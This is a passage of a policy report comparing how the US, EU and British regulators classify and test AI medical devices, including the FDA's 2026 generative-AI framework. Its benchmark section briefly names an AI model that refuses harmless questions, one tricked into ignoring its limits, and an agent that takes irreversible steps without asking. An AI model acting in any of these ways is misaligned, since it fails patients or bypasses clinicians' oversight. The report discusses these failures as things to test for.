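The British guidance dismayed doctors and patient advocates, who said it relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products without training them to do so (BMJ Group's *AI scribes*). The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) was concerned that responsibility would fall on individual clinicians and hospital trusts. Their worry is reasonable, because if a summary leaves out a patient's remark about chest pain, the next doctor to read it may miss a heart problem, even though the tool made no suggestions of its own. The MHRA acknowledges that generative AI can invent information, but the main protection for tools outside the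 definition is the clinician's review, and doctors use these tools largely to save time on notes.

### One diagnostic tool in three jurisdictions

Suppose a company sells hospitals a language model that reads a patient's record and suggests one diagnosis to the doctor. A woman has been tired for months and has gained weight, and her blood tests show low thyroid hormone. The tool suggests an underactive thyroid.

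In the United States, the tool uses medical information, advises a doctor and leaves time for the doctor to check. If it also shows which results led to the suggestion, it fails the four criteria for software that isn't a device only because it gives a single diagnosis. The January policy still lets the company sell it without FDA review, because the alternatives are highly improbable. If the blood tests were normal, however, tiredness could mean depression, poor sleep or many other things, and a tool that named only one would not qualify for enforcement discretion. A tool that listed the possibilities could meet all four criteria and not be a device. A company that wants to avoid review therefore has a good reason to make its tool show alternatives, which is probably also better for patients.

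In the EU the tool is at least class IIa, because a doctor will use its output to make a diagnosis. Its class could easily be higher, because a tool that covers every disease will sometimes be used on patients with cancer or a heart attack, where a mistake could kill. In either case, a notified body must assess the tool, and it is high-risk under the AI Act.

In Britain the tool is a medical device, probably Class IIa, because it provides a diagnosis by itself. The company might argue that the tool only informs the doctor and declare it Class I. The MHRA has made that argument harder by advising that even an estimate of a disease's likelihood can amount to direct diagnosis if the maker intends clinicians to rely on it when choosing treatment.

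The table shows what happens when one fact changes and the others stay the same.

| Situation | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor uses the tool in a routine case | Device, but no FDA enforcement if only one diagnosis is appropriate | Class IIa or higher, and high-risk | Probably Class IIa |
| The user is a patient | Device under FDA oversight | No change | Class IIa, with less room to argue for Class I |
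| The case is an emergency | Device under FDA oversight | Probably class IIb or III, and high-risk | Usually no change |
| The tool also reads a scan | Device under FDA oversight | Usually no change | Usually no change |

Each change brings the tool under review in the United States, because the exemption depends on who uses the software, how quickly they must act and what data it analyses. If the woman used the tool herself, no health professional would check its suggestion. If she arrived unconscious, the doctor would have no time to check it. If the tool analysed an ultrasound image of her thyroid, it would lose the exemption, which excludes software that analyses medical images, although it could read the radiologist's report of the same image and remain exempt.

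Under Rule 11, the European class depends mainly on the harm a wrong decision could cause, so an emergency raises it but a change of user or data usually doesn't. The AI Act separately lists systems for emergency patient triage as high-risk. The British class depends on how directly the software provides a diagnosis. Software for patients may fall into Class IIa even if it gives only an "indicative" diagnosis. An emergency raises the class to IIb only if the software monitors vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger.

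The American approach lets low-risk tools reach doctors sooner and concentrates the FDA's work on cases where a doctor is least able to catch a mistake. But routine cases can also end badly. A missed cancer may look like ordinary tiredness for months. The European test suits such cases better because it starts from the possible harm.

### Chatbots that disclaim a medical purpose

The woman could also paste her blood results into ChatGPT and get the same diagnosis. A general-purpose chatbot is not usually a medical device, because its maker offers it for general questions and tells users not to treat it as a doctor.

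A disclaimer alone does not determine whether software is a medical device in any jurisdiction. FDA regulations allow the agency to infer a product's intended use from its design and distribution as well as from the company's claims. The MHRA does not accept "this product is not for diagnosis" if the maker makes or implies medical claims elsewhere, such as on its website or in a sales presentation. But the MHRA also considers that misuse and unintended outputs do not by themselves give a product a new purpose. The preamble to the EU's Regulation excludes general-purpose software even when people use it in health care. A chatbot company is therefore fairly safe from device regulation as long as its marketing and design match its disclaimer.

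Health features make the match harder to maintain. In January 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, which lets users connect their medical records, and stated that it is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. A service that reads someone's medical records is difficult to describe as general-purpose. The US exclusion for decision support does not apply, because the users are patients. The product's status depends largely on whether explaining a person's own test results counts as diagnosis, and the two are hard to separate. For example, "Your thyroid hormone is low, which often means an underactive thyroid" is arguably both an explanation and a diagnosis.

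OpenEvidence is in a different position because it is openly intended for medical use by clinicians. Under US law it can stay outside the definition by meeting the four criteria. A doctor who asks about treatments for kidney disease and receives several options with links to the studies is probably using unregulated decision support. But there is no time to read the studies when the question is what to do about a patient in cardiac arrest. The FDA looks at the maker's intended use, so one urgent question does not turn the whole service into a device. A company that promoted its chatbot for emergencies would find it much harder to argue that the product is not a device.

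### Claimed purpose or actual use?

Defenders of the present approach can point out that a company needs to know whether device law applies before it sells a product. The company controls what it claims about the product but not how customers use it. If actual use determined whether the law applied, a spreadsheet would become a medical device when a nurse calculated a dose with it, and the software company might never find out. Reviewers also need a definite claim to test. They can check whether a program detects strokes on brain scans, but they cannot test a chatbot on everything someone might ask it.

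One argument for classifying software by its actual use is that patients face the same risk however a company advertises it. The RCP warned that regulators could treat similar note-taking tools differently because of how companies market them rather than how they work in practice. The MHRA's own example of two identical summarising tools shows that this can happen. A rule based on claims also gives companies a reason to understate what a powerful product does.

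AI companies have a weaker claim than makers of older products to not knowing how their products are used. The maker of a scalpel cannot watch surgeons use it, but a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can count how many people ask for a diagnosis. The Harvard research on OpenEvidence similarly classified clinicians' queries. It is harder to decide what the law should do with such a count. Even if only one question in a hundred were medical, a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could answer more medical questions than any specialist product. But if the law classified the whole chatbot as a medical device, its maker might block health questions, including those from people who cannot afford a doctor.

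The MHRA has suggested a sensible middle course, advising makers to consider what a reasonable user would expect from the way they have designed and presented a product. Under that test, an invitation to upload medical records would count for more than a disclaimer in small print, and the nurse's spreadsheet would not be a medical device. For now, though, this is only guidance, and the British regulations still define a device's purpose by what its maker writes in the labelling, instructions and advertising.

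## What must be shown before a device is sold

Once a program counts as a medical device, its maker must support its claims about the program with evidence. How much evidence is required depends mainly on the risk to patients and, in the United States, on whether a similar product is already on sale. Few makers have to show that using the program improves patients' health.

### Three routes to market in the United States

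The FDA sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate risk) and Class III (high risk). Makers can sell most Class I devices without review. The others reach the market by three main routes.

| Route | Which devices | What the maker must show | What the FDA's decision certifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Low or moderate risk, with a similar device legally on sale | The device has the same intended use as the older one and is at least as safe and effective | Substantial equivalence to the older device |
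| De Novo classification | Low or moderate risk, with no similar device on sale | Safety and effectiveness, given the controls the FDA sets for the new type | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, and a new type that later devices can be compared with |
| Premarket approval | High risk | Safety and effectiveness in their own right, with clinical evidence | Reasonable assurance that this device is safe and effective |

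Most AI devices are in Class II and reached the market through 510(k) clearance, according to the Congressional Research Service. The maker names an older device, called the predicate, and compares the two products' intended use, design and performance. If the technology differs, the maker must show that the differences do not make the new product less safe or effective. The average submission now exceeds 1,000 pages, according to the FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process*, but the FDA's *Content of a 510(k)* notes that most devices cleared this way need no clinical data.

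In a De Novo decision, the FDA also writes "special controls" that later devices of the same type must meet. In 2018 it used this route for OsteoDetect, software for finding wrist fractures on X-rays. ORTHOWORLD's *Imagen Gains FDA Clearance for Fracture Diagnostic Software* reported that the company submitted a study of 1,000 past images, which compared the software with three hand surgeons, and another of 200 past cases.

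The special controls for this type of software are fairly demanding. The maker must test the program by itself, on images that represent the patients it is meant for. It must also show that clinicians detect or diagnose disease better with the program than without it. But a maker can meet both requirements using stored images, without following any patients.

### How one clearance leads to another

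Transpara, made by the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, marks suspicious areas on mammograms and scores each examination from 1 to 10. Its predicate in 2018 was OsteoDetect, which finds broken wrists. Both products help a clinician detect and diagnose disease on an image, but the special controls still required ScreenPoint to test Transpara on mammograms.

The company ran a reader study, in which clinicians interpret the same stored images with and without the software. According to Innolitics, a firm that republishes FDA device summaries, fourteen radiologists read 240 examinations, and their average AUC rose from 0.866 without the software to 0.886 with it. AUC measures how well a reader ranks patients with a disease above patients without it, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is a perfect ranking. The gain was small but statistically significant. However, the conditions were artificial because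 100 of the 240 examinations showed cancer, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in ordinary screening.

Later versions relied partly on this result. For version 1.5, ScreenPoint ran no new clinical study. Innolitics records that the company cited the reader study of version 1.3 and tested the new software on its own. Version 1.6 had its own reader study, with 18 radiologists and 240 three-dimensional mammograms. A table in *Performance evaluation methods for improvements at post-market* shows that the company again tested only the software for version 1.7.

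The FDA (2024) cleared Transpara 2.1 in November 2024, with version 1.7.2 as the predicate. ScreenPoint had changed the algorithms and added a comparison with the patient's earlier mammograms. It tested the new version on 10,207 stored examinations from seven EU countries and the United States, including 1,350 with cancer, and found that it outperformed the older one. The test was large for the field, but the company's summary describes no new study of radiologists using the program. The reader study on ordinary two-dimensional mammograms was by then six years old.

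Transpara improved along the way, but performance can also decline over a chain of comparisons. If each new device could be two percentage points less sensitive than its predicate and still count as equivalent, sensitivity could fall from 90% to 80% after five new devices. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, a study of a surgical robot, argues that small design differences can also accumulate until a substantially altered device counts as equivalent, and that a flaw in the predicate may pass to its successors. It cites one estimate that about 4.3% of devices name a predicate that has been recalled.

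Long chains of predicates are normal for AI devices. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* traced the predicates of the 155 AI devices that the FDA cleared through 510(k) in 2024. The devices relied on 141 different primary predicates, of which 137 had come through 510(k) and only four through De Novo. Fifty of the predicates did not use AI. These figures do not measure how good the tests were at each step.

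The FDA defends the system by saying that fewer than 2% of 510(k) devices a year are subject to a recall in the two more serious categories. Since 1976, it has also barred makers from using 1,758 older devices as predicates.

FDA reviewers also examine how well a device was tested. In October 2025 Harrison.ai petitioned for some radiology software to be exempt from 510(k) review if the maker already had a similar clearance. The FDA refused in April 2026. Carey reported one of the agency's reasons in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. Over several years, the FDA had put on hold every device it eventually cleared in one category of image-reading software, in each case partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of the makers had previous clearances. This is good evidence that review catches weak testing, but the standard the FDA applied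 to those tests seldom includes patients' health.

### Assessment by a notified body in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires every device to meet set safety and performance requirements, rather than to match an older product. The maker of a device in class IIa or above hires a notified body to check that it meets them. The notified body audits the company's procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products. It also examines the technical documentation for every device in class III and for a sample of those in classes IIa and IIb.

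The documentation includes a clinical evaluation, in which the maker gathers evidence that the device performs as claimed and that its benefits outweigh its risks. If the notified body is satisfied, it issues a certificate that lasts up to five years, and the maker can put the CE mark on the product and sell it throughout the EU. Certification therefore requires more than equivalence to an existing device, but it doesn't always require a trial. The Regulation generally requires new clinical investigations only for implants and class III devices, so makers of other software can rely largely on published studies and stored scans.

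A European maker may also use clinical data from an equivalent device, but it must have enough access to those data to justify the comparison. That is difficult when a competitor owns them, so chains of comparison between rival companies' devices are harder to build than in the United States. European evidence is harder for outsiders to check, because the EU requires a public summary of clinical performance only for implants and class III devices, while the FDA publishes summaries of 510(k) submissions. Much of the research on what regulators accept therefore concerns American devices.

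The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems will also apply to medical devices from August 2028. The law firm Taylor Wessing lists them as risk management, data governance, technical documentation, transparency, human oversight, logging, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and monitoring after sale. A notified body will check whether a device meets them as part of its assessment under device law.

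Device law already covers much of this, including risk management and documentation. The main addition is closer attention to data. The maker of a program that reads mammograms will have to show that the images used to train and test it were relevant, sufficiently representative of the women it is meant for, and examined for bias. Risk management will have to cover fundamental rights, such as freedom from discrimination, as well as health and safety. The maker must state the program's accuracy in the instructions and design it to withstand errors and faults, such as a corrupted image.

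The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but leaves the figure to the maker, the notified body and technical standards, which were still missing when legislators agreed to postpone the rules in May 2026. It does not require a trial of patient outcomes. To reduce duplication, the Commission can lift AI Act requirements that device law already covers, and its proposal of December 2025 would go further and make device law the main framework.

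### Recalls and missing evidence

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) examined whether thin evidence before sale leads to recalls afterwards. They matched 950 AI devices on the FDA's list with the agency's recall database in November 2024. They then sorted the devices by whether the public summaries reported no clinical validation, a test on past data or a prospective trial, which follows new patients.

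Sixty devices, or 6.3%, had been recalled, some more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. Of these, 109 involved errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported validation, after adjustment for company type, clearance period and medical specialty. The 95% confidence interval was 1.6 to 4.7, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

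Other explanations are possible. The odds of a recall were also 5.9 times as high for publicly traded companies, which the researchers suggest may reflect pressure from investors to launch early. But large publicly traded companies also sell many of the scanners that contain AI, and a scanner has more parts that can fail than software alone. The researchers did not adjust for this.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) looked at hardware. The researchers followed 903 devices from authorisation until August 2024 and combined American reports of problems with safety notices from 18 European countries. Forty-three devices had been recalled, half of them within about 15 months.

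| Type of device | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical performance study reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No clinical performance study | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information on studies missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |
| Software alone | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |

In the raw figures, devices without a study were recalled about three times as often as devices with one. After the researchers allowed for hardware and other differences, devices with missing information had a recall rate only 1.39 times that of devices with a study (plausible range 0.84 to 3.52), so the true difference could be nil. Hardware had a much clearer effect, with a rate 4.45 times as high (1.92 to 10.66). Ren and colleagues still conclude that missing evidence raises the risk, because they counted any factor that was at least 80% likely to do so. That test is lenient, and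 a study with only 43 recalls could hardly settle the question.

A device can be recalled for reasons other than a faulty algorithm. The most commonly reported problems with the recalled products concerned how people used them (12 products), followed by the software's operation (11) and its output (10). Even in the count by Lee and colleagues, 27 recalls concerned physical or biochemical hazards. The absence of a recall also does not show that a device works. If a program and the radiologist both miss a tumour, perhaps nobody will connect the later diagnosis with the software, and a company that corrects the fault in a routine update may never call the update a recall.

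Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, used links in the FDA's summaries to look for registered trials of all 1,357 AI devices the agency had authorised by 5 December 2025. They found trials for 34 devices (2.5%), published papers for 12 and tests of patient outcomes for three. The main result in most of the 34 trials was accuracy or a similar measure, and 25 of the trials enrolled fewer than 500 people.

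The figure of three is best read as a minimum, because the search could miss a trial that the FDA's summary did not link to. The summary for Transpara 2.1, for example, mentions no registered trial, even though an earlier version was tested in one of the largest trials in the field. The study also had no comparison group of devices without AI, so it cannot show that AI devices are worse in this respect than the rest of the industry. Still, the search would have to have missed a great many trials to change the overall picture, since it found trials for three of the 1,059 radiology devices.

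### The Swedish mammography trial

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on the trial of Transpara at four screening sites in Sweden. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual in Europe. In the AI-supported group, the software sent low-risk examinations to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and it marked suspicious areas for them.

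The researchers then waited two years to count interval cancers, which are those diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next round. These are often more aggressive than cancers found at screening.

| Result | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
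| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The higher sensitivity is unlikely to be due to chance, and false alarms did not increase. An earlier analysis of the same trial found that radiologists had 44% less reading work, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

The result for interval cancers is weaker than some of the coverage implied. ecancer reported that AI reduced them by 12%, but the plausible range ran from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The researchers set out to show that AI was no more than 20% worse, and narrowly succeeded. The software also helped to find 76 more cancers at screening, while interval cancers fell by only 11. Many of the additional tumours would probably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. Longer follow-up should help to distinguish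 these two groups.

A retrospective test could not have produced this comparison. With old mammograms, researchers know only about the cancers that were eventually found, and they have to guess how a radiologist would have responded to the software's warnings. In the trial, radiologists acted on the warnings, and women were called back or sent home. The trial assigned women to AI-supported screening at random, so the two groups were alike in age, health and everything else apart from small random differences. A difference in results can therefore be attributed to the screening method.

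Although the trial was randomised, other hospitals might not see the same benefit. The women all lived in one country, the sites used one make of mammography machine, and the radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. The researchers did not collect data on race or ethnicity. The trial also did not measure deaths from breast cancer, which would have taken many more years.

Even so, the trial took almost five years to produce its main result. The first women joined in April 2021, the last in December 2022, and the result appeared in January 2026. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) reports that the trial used Transpara 1.7.0. The FDA had cleared a newer version, 2.1, 14 months before the result appeared.

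### Should every device have an outcome trial?

Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that makers should test a device in three stages. They would test it on diverse past data before clearance, then on at least 500 patients in ordinary care around the time of clearance, and afterwards in an outcome trial of at least 2,000 people. Accurate software can still do no good, for instance if doctors ignore it or if it finds disease that needs no treatment, and only a study of patients will reveal that.

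The usual objection is that the version tested will be out of date by publication, as it was in the Swedish case. Abulibdeh and colleagues also acknowledge this obstacle. But it matters only if the new version behaves differently enough to undo the result, and researchers can check that much faster than they can repeat a trial.

Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran Transpara 1.7 and 2.1 on the same 117,709 Norwegian examinations from 2009 to 2018. The newer version gave the highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers the share hardly changed, from 45.0% to 44.5%, although 23 of these cancers rose to the highest score and 24 dropped out of it. The newer version also gave the highest score to more of the healthy women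 whom radiologists had called back.

On this evidence, the Swedish result probably still holds for version 2.1, although Larsen and colleagues used old images from two centres and could not observe how radiologists would respond to the new scores. The trial partly tested a way of working, sending low-risk mammograms to one reader instead of two, and that can outlast several versions of the software. Companies sometimes also rely on evidence from earlier versions when they seek clearance. ScreenPoint, for example, used a reader study of version 1.3 to support version 1.5. A company that does this cannot easily dismiss a trial because it tested an older version.

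Cost is a better objection. The FDA authorised 335 AI devices in 2025, and a trial as large as the Swedish one for each would need more than 35 million participants in total. Smaller trials would be enough for many products, but not for rare outcomes. At the Swedish rate of interval cancer, a trial of 2,000 women, the minimum that Abulibdeh and colleagues propose, would have fewer than two cases in each group, too few for a meaningful result. A trial of deaths or readmissions would waste money at any size if the tool only measures the angle of a bone.

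It makes more sense to reserve outcome trials for products that change who receives care or how many people check a result, and to require quicker comparisons, like the Norwegian one, when the software changes. Similar products could share a trial if it tested a common way of using them. This works less well for generative AI, where a new foundation model may change the product far more than an update changes image-reading software.

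Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that expire unless the maker supplies confirming data. Useful products could then reach patients while the trial runs, and companies would have a reason to finish it. But the FDA would have to be willing to let a clearance lapse even if hundreds of hospitals had reorganised their work around the software.

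## How regulators propose to test generative AI

Regulators have not yet settled how to test generative AI. It is harder to test than image-reading software such as Transpara, which gives the same kind of answer every time. The main American proposal is the FDA's discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, published on 18 August 2026. In the FDA's announcement, Michelle Tarver, who directs the agency's device centre, called the approach a potential model for regulators around the world.

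The FDA's discussion paper runs to 30 pages and asks the public 26 questions. It is neither guidance nor law, and the FDA states that it does not change agency policy or tell companies what evidence to submit. The paper also leaves open whether the agency has the legal power to do what it describes. Many companies had expected draft guidance. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warned that formal policy could be months or years away.

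### Why a sample of answers is not enough

An image-reading AI's results on a large sample of stored mammograms are a fair guide to how well it will read new ones if the new mammograms resemble the sample and each answer is either right or wrong.

Neither condition holds for a chatbot. Twenty yes-or-no symptoms already allow more than a million combinations, and patients can describe them in any words, leave some out or change the subject. The replies vary just as much, and the same question may get a different reply the next day. A tester also cannot simply mark each reply right or wrong, because one might name the right disease but give the wrong dose. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reported the FDA's conclusion that there may be too many possible inputs and outputs for the usual sampling to be practical.

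Sampling can still show roughly how often a chatbot makes common mistakes, but it is poor at ruling out rare ones. If a company tests 3,000 typical conversations and finds no dangerous reply, it can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about one in 1,000. A service with a million medical conversations a month could still give almost 1,000 dangerous replies each month.

The FDA modeled its alternative on how medicine assesses doctors. Medical schools and licensing bodies cannot test a student on every patient the student will ever meet, so they set examinations and then watch the new doctor work under supervision. Under the FDA's version, which it calls a "competency-based" approach, a company would first put its device through a set of standard tests and then show how it performs with real or realistic patients. The company would have to test the finished product, because the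 instructions, safeguards and screen design it adds can all change what the underlying foundation model produces. Some researchers would go further and license AI as if it were a clinician.

### The risk grid

How much testing a product needs would depend on its place on a two-axis grid. The horizontal axis measures what the software does and how independently. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes four positions.

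| Position | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Informational, non-directive | Gives information without urging any action | A risk score for a future heart attack or stroke |
| Informational, action-directing | Tells the user what to do | A strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care |
| Action-taking, supervised | Acts while a clinician oversees it | Starting a set of treatment orders that a clinician checks |
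| Action-taking, fully autonomous | Acts alone | Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat |

The vertical axis measures the harm that would follow if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives several of the FDA's examples. Advice to put hydrocortisone cream on a poison ivy rash ranks low. Advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain or how to adjust a dose of long-acting insulin ranks high, even though the software only provides information. Prescribing antibiotics for strep throat without a doctor ranks below starting a stroke patient on clot-dissolving drugs, which can cause fatal bleeding.

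A product's risk can also be higher when its users are less able to notice a mistake. Patients may be less able to do so than doctors, and general practitioners less able than specialists. Software that reports a measurement does not tell anyone what to do, but the FDA may still rank it as higher risk because users often cannot check the number. A conversation can begin with general information and end with an instruction, so the FDA would look at how whole conversations are likely to develop. An instruction would still count as an instruction if the software added "talk to your doctor."

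Three hypothetical products show how the grid might work. The first is the language model from the thyroid example, which suggests a diagnosis to a hospital doctor. The second is a chatbot that tells people at home whether to call an ambulance for chest pain. The third is an agent that phones people with diabetes and changes their insulin dose under a doctor's supervision.

| Product | Activity | Harm from a wrong output | Likely overall risk |
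|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid diagnosis tool | Informational, non-directive | Moderate, because the doctor can check and there is time to correct a mistake | Low to medium |
| Chest-pain chatbot | Informational, action-directing | Severe, because a missed heart attack can kill | High |
| Insulin agent | Action-taking, supervised | Severe, because too much insulin can cause unconsciousness or death | Highest of the three |

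The thyroid tool is the hardest to place on the axis. If it writes "consistent with an underactive thyroid", it only informs the doctor. If it adds "start thyroid hormone", it directs an action. If it enters the diagnosis in the patient's record, it probably takes an action, because the FDA counts assigning a diagnosis as one. The company could move the product two positions by changing one sentence and one button. The insulin agent's place depends on what supervision means, since a doctor who approves every change offers much more protection than one who reads a weekly summary.

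The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) raised this problem. The Chamber, a business federation whose members include device makers and foundation model companies, supports the two axes but wants objective criteria for placing a product on them. Without such criteria, it argued, companies may describe similar devices differently. Sharp boundaries could also encourage companies to design products around the boundaries instead of the actual risk. The thyroid example suggests both concerns are justified.

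The FDA also has not explained how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to Classes I, II and III, as Covington pointed out. The grid does not determine whether a product is a medical device.

### Ten benchmarks

A benchmark is a reusable set of test questions or cases with a fixed way of scoring the answers. The FDA names ten elements that benchmarks could cover, and a company would use those that suit its product. Innolitics lists all ten.

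| Group | Element | A failure might be |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising danger and escalating | Reassuring someone whose chest pain is getting worse |
| Safety | Staying within its intended scope | Giving cancer advice after a user tricks it into ignoring its limits |
| Safety | Expressing uncertainty | Stating outdated advice with full confidence |
| Clinical proficiency | Clinical knowledge | Recommending two drugs that are dangerous together |
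| Clinical proficiency | Gathering and analysing information | Settling on a diagnosis without asking an obvious question |
| Clinical proficiency | Working with numbers | Confusing pounds with kilograms when calculating a dose |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Explaining a treatment in words the patient cannot follow |
| Generalisability | Consistency | Changing its advice when the user rewords the question |
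| Generalisability | Performance across groups | Misunderstanding people with a particular accent |
| Agents only | Acting safely | Taking an irreversible step without asking a person |

A chatbot can also fail by being too cautious. It fails the scope test if it refuses harmless questions, and the escalation test if it sends every patient to hospital.

The company would have to set its methods and pass marks before testing. The people who judge the answers should be independent of both the device maker and the foundation model's developer. The FDA is open to letting another language model judge the answers, if it is equally independent.

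A foundation model may have learned the answers to a public benchmark during training, and a benchmark on which every model scores 98% no longer separates good products from bad ones. The FDA therefore asks whether outside organisations could keep secret sets of test cases, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

HealthBench is a large medical benchmark that OpenAI published in 2025. Arora, Wei and colleagues built it from 5,000 conversations, each with its own criteria for a good reply, written by a group of 262 physicians. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model graded the replies. The company's o3 model scored 60%, compared with 32% for the older GPT-4o. The benchmark was a reasonable way to follow OpenAI's progress, but it would not meet the FDA's standard of independence, because OpenAI made the test, the grading model and the models being tested.

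The FDA also does not explain how a company should choose its pass mark. Lenz (2026) argued in *Regulating a Moving Target* that this question should come before any discussion of risk and testing. A score of 95% could be excellent for a chatbot that explains test results but unacceptable for one that gives urgent advice, if the other 5% includes missed heart attacks.

### Five forms of clinical confirmation

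A good benchmark score does not show how a product performs in a clinic or a patient's home. The FDA therefore describes five further kinds of test, which it calls clinical confirmation. The table lists them in order of increasing rigor and risk to patients.

| Method | How it works | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The company runs the product on information from past patients | How people would respond to the output |
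| Shadow deployment | The product runs in a working clinic, but its outputs do not affect care | How people would respond to the output |
| Standardised patients | Trained actors play patients and talk to the product | The confusion or fear of someone who is really ill |
| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge the product's work on real cases | Whether patients understand and follow the advice |
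| Prospective study | Researchers follow new patients while the product is in use, sometimes in a randomised trial | Rare harms, unless the study is very large |

The FDA does not expect every product to need a prospective study. It also asks companies and researchers how large these tests should be and what they should measure.

Many medical questions have no single correct answer, so the FDA suggests comparing a product with clinicians. The standard could be the consensus of a qualified panel or the performance of a "median clinician", according to Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026). If doctors will use the product, researchers might test the doctor and the software together.

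Researchers could also compare the product with the care patients would otherwise get, which may be a long wait or nothing. This is fair to a product that helps people who cannot see a doctor, but it could make a mediocre product look good. The same product might harm people who can see a doctor if it persuaded them to cancel an appointment.

### What studies of medical advice have found

The best evidence on ordinary users suggests that benchmarks alone would be a poor basis for approving a chatbot for patients. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them to work out what might be wrong and what help to seek, such as a general practitioner or an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or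 any other source they liked, such as a search engine.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Below 34.5% | Below 44.2% |

People who used a model did no better than those who used other sources. The models had the medical knowledge, but much of it did not help the users. Some left out important details, and others did not act on a correct suggestion.

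The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. The participants were also imagining an illness, and people with real symptoms might describe them more carefully. Even so, the study bears directly on the FDA's possible use of simulations and virtual patients as a source of test data. Bean and colleagues found that neither standard medical benchmarks nor conversations with simulated patients predicted the failures they saw with people. If patients will use a chatbot alone, the company should have to test it with untrained members of the public, whatever its benchmark scores.

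Even when the models worked alone, they were weaker at advising on urgency. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2026) tested the version of ChatGPT Health available soon after its January 2026 launch. Clinicians wrote 60 cases, and the researchers varied details such as the patient's sex and what relatives said about the symptoms, producing 960 replies.

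ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of its replies to emergencies. It recognised classic emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reactions, but advised some patients with a dangerous complication of diabetes to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to hospital at once. In borderline cases, it was more likely to change its advice when a friend or relative played down the symptoms.

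All 960 replies came from variations on 60 cases, so the 52% figure depends heavily on which emergencies the clinicians chose and can't be taken as the share of real emergencies that ChatGPT Health mishandles. The result still shows why the FDA wants a separate test of escalation, because a high average score can hide repeated failures on a few deadly conditions.

Results have been better where professionals use the model. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) examined 39,849 visits to 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi. A tool based on GPT-4o checked clinicians' notes during the visit and warned them of possible mistakes. Independent physicians judged that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The study found no statistically significant difference in patient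 outcomes. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, took part in the research.

GPT-4o therefore appeared to help clinicians in Nairobi but not members of the public in Britain. The studies differ too much to compare directly, but training could plausibly explain part of the difference, since clinicians know which facts to record and can reject a bad suggestion. This supports the FDA's idea of ranking products for patients higher on the grid. The Chamber opposes any such presumption and argues that a tool which prepares a patient for a later appointment is much less risky than one that recommends an immediate change of medication. That example is sound, but it involves a doctor who sees the patient afterwards, a protection that patients lack when they act on a tool's advice alone.

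### Master files for foundation models

A company that builds a medical product on another firm's foundation model may know little about how the model was trained. The FDA suggests a voluntary Foundation Model Device Master File, through which the model's developer could give the agency confidential information about it. With the developer's permission, device makers could then refer to the file in their own applications without seeing its contents.

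The lawyer Brigid Bondoc compared this to drug regulation in an interview with MedTech Dive. A company that makes gel capsules may not want to reveal its recipe to the drug companies that buy them, but the FDA needs to know what the capsules contain. The file for a foundation model could cover its design, the sources of its training data, its known failures in health care and its results for different groups of patients. It could also record whether the developer promises to tell customers before changing the model.

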